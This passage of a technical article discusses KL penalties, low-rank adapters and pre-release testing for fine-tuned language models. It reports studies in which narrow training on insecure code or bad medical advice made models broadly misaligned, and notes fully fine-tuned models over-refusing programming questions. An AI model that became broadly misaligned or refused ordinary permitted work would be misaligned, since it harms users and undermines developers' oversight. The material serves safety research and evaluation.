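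The arithmetic failure is more severe than the stated KL coefficient of 0.1 should cause. If the loss averages both the training term and the KL term over tokens, minimizing it raises a taught token's probability from 0.1% to about 97%. The code may have weighted KL more heavily, for example by summing it over tokens.

A smaller coefficient can give a better trade-off. In a 2026 revision, Kaczér and colleagues report these results for the medical data, from one run per setting:

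| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers, general questions (%) | Misaligned answers, medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

A penalty coefficient of 0.03 halved the broader misbehaviour without reducing what the model learned about the medical task. On the code data, the same coefficient reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no loss of learning.

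The revision also measured how much the penalty reduces the gains from reinforcement learning, using GRPO on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty, but only to 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 78% at $\beta = 0.3$. At $\beta = 1$ it fell to 61%.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that weakens during training to limit the harm to task learning, but still finds a trade-off between learning the task and suppressing traits picked up from another model.

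### Saying where change is forbidden

Kaczér and colleagues computed KL on the training data, so their penalty resisted the very answers that training was trying to teach. A developer can instead apply it to a separate set of prompts, $U$, on which the model should stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim U}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

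This penalty doesn't penalize new answers to the training prompts unless they also affect answers to prompts in $U$. A rank limit can't make that distinction, because it applies to a weight matrix and the model uses the same matrix for every prompt.

A rank-one adapter on the output layer illustrates the difference. Suppose a training prompt and an unrelated prompt have unit-length hidden vectors $h_t$ and $h_u$ with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Training should raise the logit of one answer by 5 on the training prompt. That answer would be harmful on the unrelated prompt, where the reference model gives it 1% of the time. The update is $ba^\top$, so the logit shift on a prompt with hidden vector $h$ is proportional to $a \cdot h$.

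| Choice of $a$ | Shift on training prompt | Shift on unrelated prompt | Harmful answer, unrelated prompt | Length of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_t$ | 5 | 2.5 | 11% | 1 |
| $(h_t - 0.5\,h_u)/0.75$ | 5 | 0 | 1% | 1.15 |

Both updates have rank one and fit the training prompt equally well. The gradient on the training prompt points along $h_t$, so ordinary training favours the first update. A KL penalty on the unrelated prompt favours the second update, because the first has a forward KL of 0.08 nats on that prompt and the second has zero.

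The narrow update also needs a longer vector to produce the same effect. Experiments suggest that narrow updates are harder to learn in real models too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was much easier to learn than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability.

A KL penalty can nevertheless keep the behaviour narrow while it is active. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used one to train a model that gave bad answers in the training subject without becoming broadly misaligned, as Kaczér and colleagues recount. But the model fitted its training data less well, and a little more training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned. A developer who weakens the penalty over time, or later continues training without it, should therefore repeat the safety tests when training ends.

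Blocking a chosen direction inside the model is less predictable. Drake and Eberstadt removed the "misaligned persona" direction from the activations while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. In another experiment, they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because training compensated for the steering. With a KL penalty on outputs, the developer needs to choose good prompts but doesn't have to guess which internal direction matters.

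### Adding refusals to reasoning models

The strongest evidence for using adapters in safety training comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who trained reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. When tested on 310 such requests, the models trained with adapters were about as safe as those trained with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on mathematics, science and programming, but adapters kept them close to those of the original models. The few losses with adapters were small, such as a slight drop in programming for the largest model.

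However, the comparison did not give full fine-tuning a fairly tuned learning rate. Both methods used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the paper reports no sweep. At the same rate, full fine-tuning's first update to a layer with 5,120 inputs is nearly eight times as large as that of a rank-1 adapter with $\alpha = 16$. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and the adapters for ten, with a checkpoint after each epoch. Those checkpoints show the effect of stopping earlier, but not of lowering the learning rate. A lower rate preserved 31 points of general ability in Lin, Wang and colleagues' medical experiment, so it might have removed much of the gap here too.

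Over-refusal also accounted for part of the measured loss of ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions. An earlier evaluation had hidden this by starting each response with a line that prompted the model to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the line because it also stopped models from reasoning before they answered. Their scores reflect what a user would experience, but count refusals as lost ability.

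Their theory doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares the methods only after training has converged. In their linear model, gradient descent learns the new task at a rate proportional to the square of the signal strength $s$ and erases the old one at a rate proportional to the square of the noise $\sigma$. If $s$ is ten times $\sigma$, then by the time full fine-tuning has removed 99% of its error on the new task, it has erased less than 5% of the old one. Stopping there would preserve both tasks without a rank limit.

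The training data may also explain the loss of reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal, in which each response has one short thought, "I should not answer this question!", before the refusal, which is very different from a reasoning model's usual output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote such data to resemble the model's own responses. Average reasoning accuracy improved by 30.2% over ordinary supervised fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, and the loss of reasoning correlated with how far the data was from the model's usual distribution. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. Much of the damage may therefore come from unfamiliar text, which a developer can change while keeping the same training method.

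It is also unclear which models benefit from an adapter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters lost their advantage on an instruction-tuned model, but Mou and colleagues recommend adapters for such models. Mou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or reinforcement learning. A rank-1 adapter is a sensible first attempt at adding refusals because it takes little compute to train, but the developer still has to test the result.

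### Checks before release

Broad behaviour tests should come first, using open-ended questions from outside the training subject. Evaluators usually sample many answers and have another model score each for alignment and coherence. A small sample can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples will contain no bad answers. Even finding none in 800 samples only rules out rates above about 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

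The format of the questions can also affect how often a model misbehaves. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's tests, the model misbehaved in 4.8% of answers when prompts used the plain format from training, but in 2.1% when they used its normal chat format, so developers should test both. It also helps to report incoherent and off-topic answers separately, because a model that hardly answers the question can look safe. Some of Drake and Eberstadt's models, for example, replied to ordinary questions with code.

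Training on harmless data of the same kind is a useful control. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, even training on good code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 1.3%, so the bad content did not cause all of the increase seen after training on bad code. A single misalignment rate can also hide different problems, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that breaks emergent misalignment into parts. The tests should include harmful requests, to check that the model still refuses them, and harmless ones, to catch over-refusal.

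Measuring KL on unrelated prompts can reveal changes that the behaviour tests weren't designed to detect. Since an average can hide a large change on a few prompts, the developer should sort the prompts by KL and read the answers to those with the highest values. Even a low KL doesn't guarantee safety. Under Jung and colleagues' bound, ruling out a rise of more than one percentage point in bad responses would require a KL of at most 0.0002 nats per response, and few useful adapters will have a KL that low. If training used a KL penalty on some of these prompts, the developer should use new ones for the check, since the model may have changed only where the penalty didn't apply.

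Finally, the developer should run the same prompts with the adapter switched off to see which failures the adapter introduced and which the original model already had. The developer should compare the answers prompt by prompt, because an adapter that fixes ten unsafe answers and causes ten others leaves the overall rate unchanged, even though the new failures may be worse. If the adapter fails these tests, a smaller $\lambda$ or an earlier checkpoint might pass, but the developer should rerun the full set on whichever version will be released.
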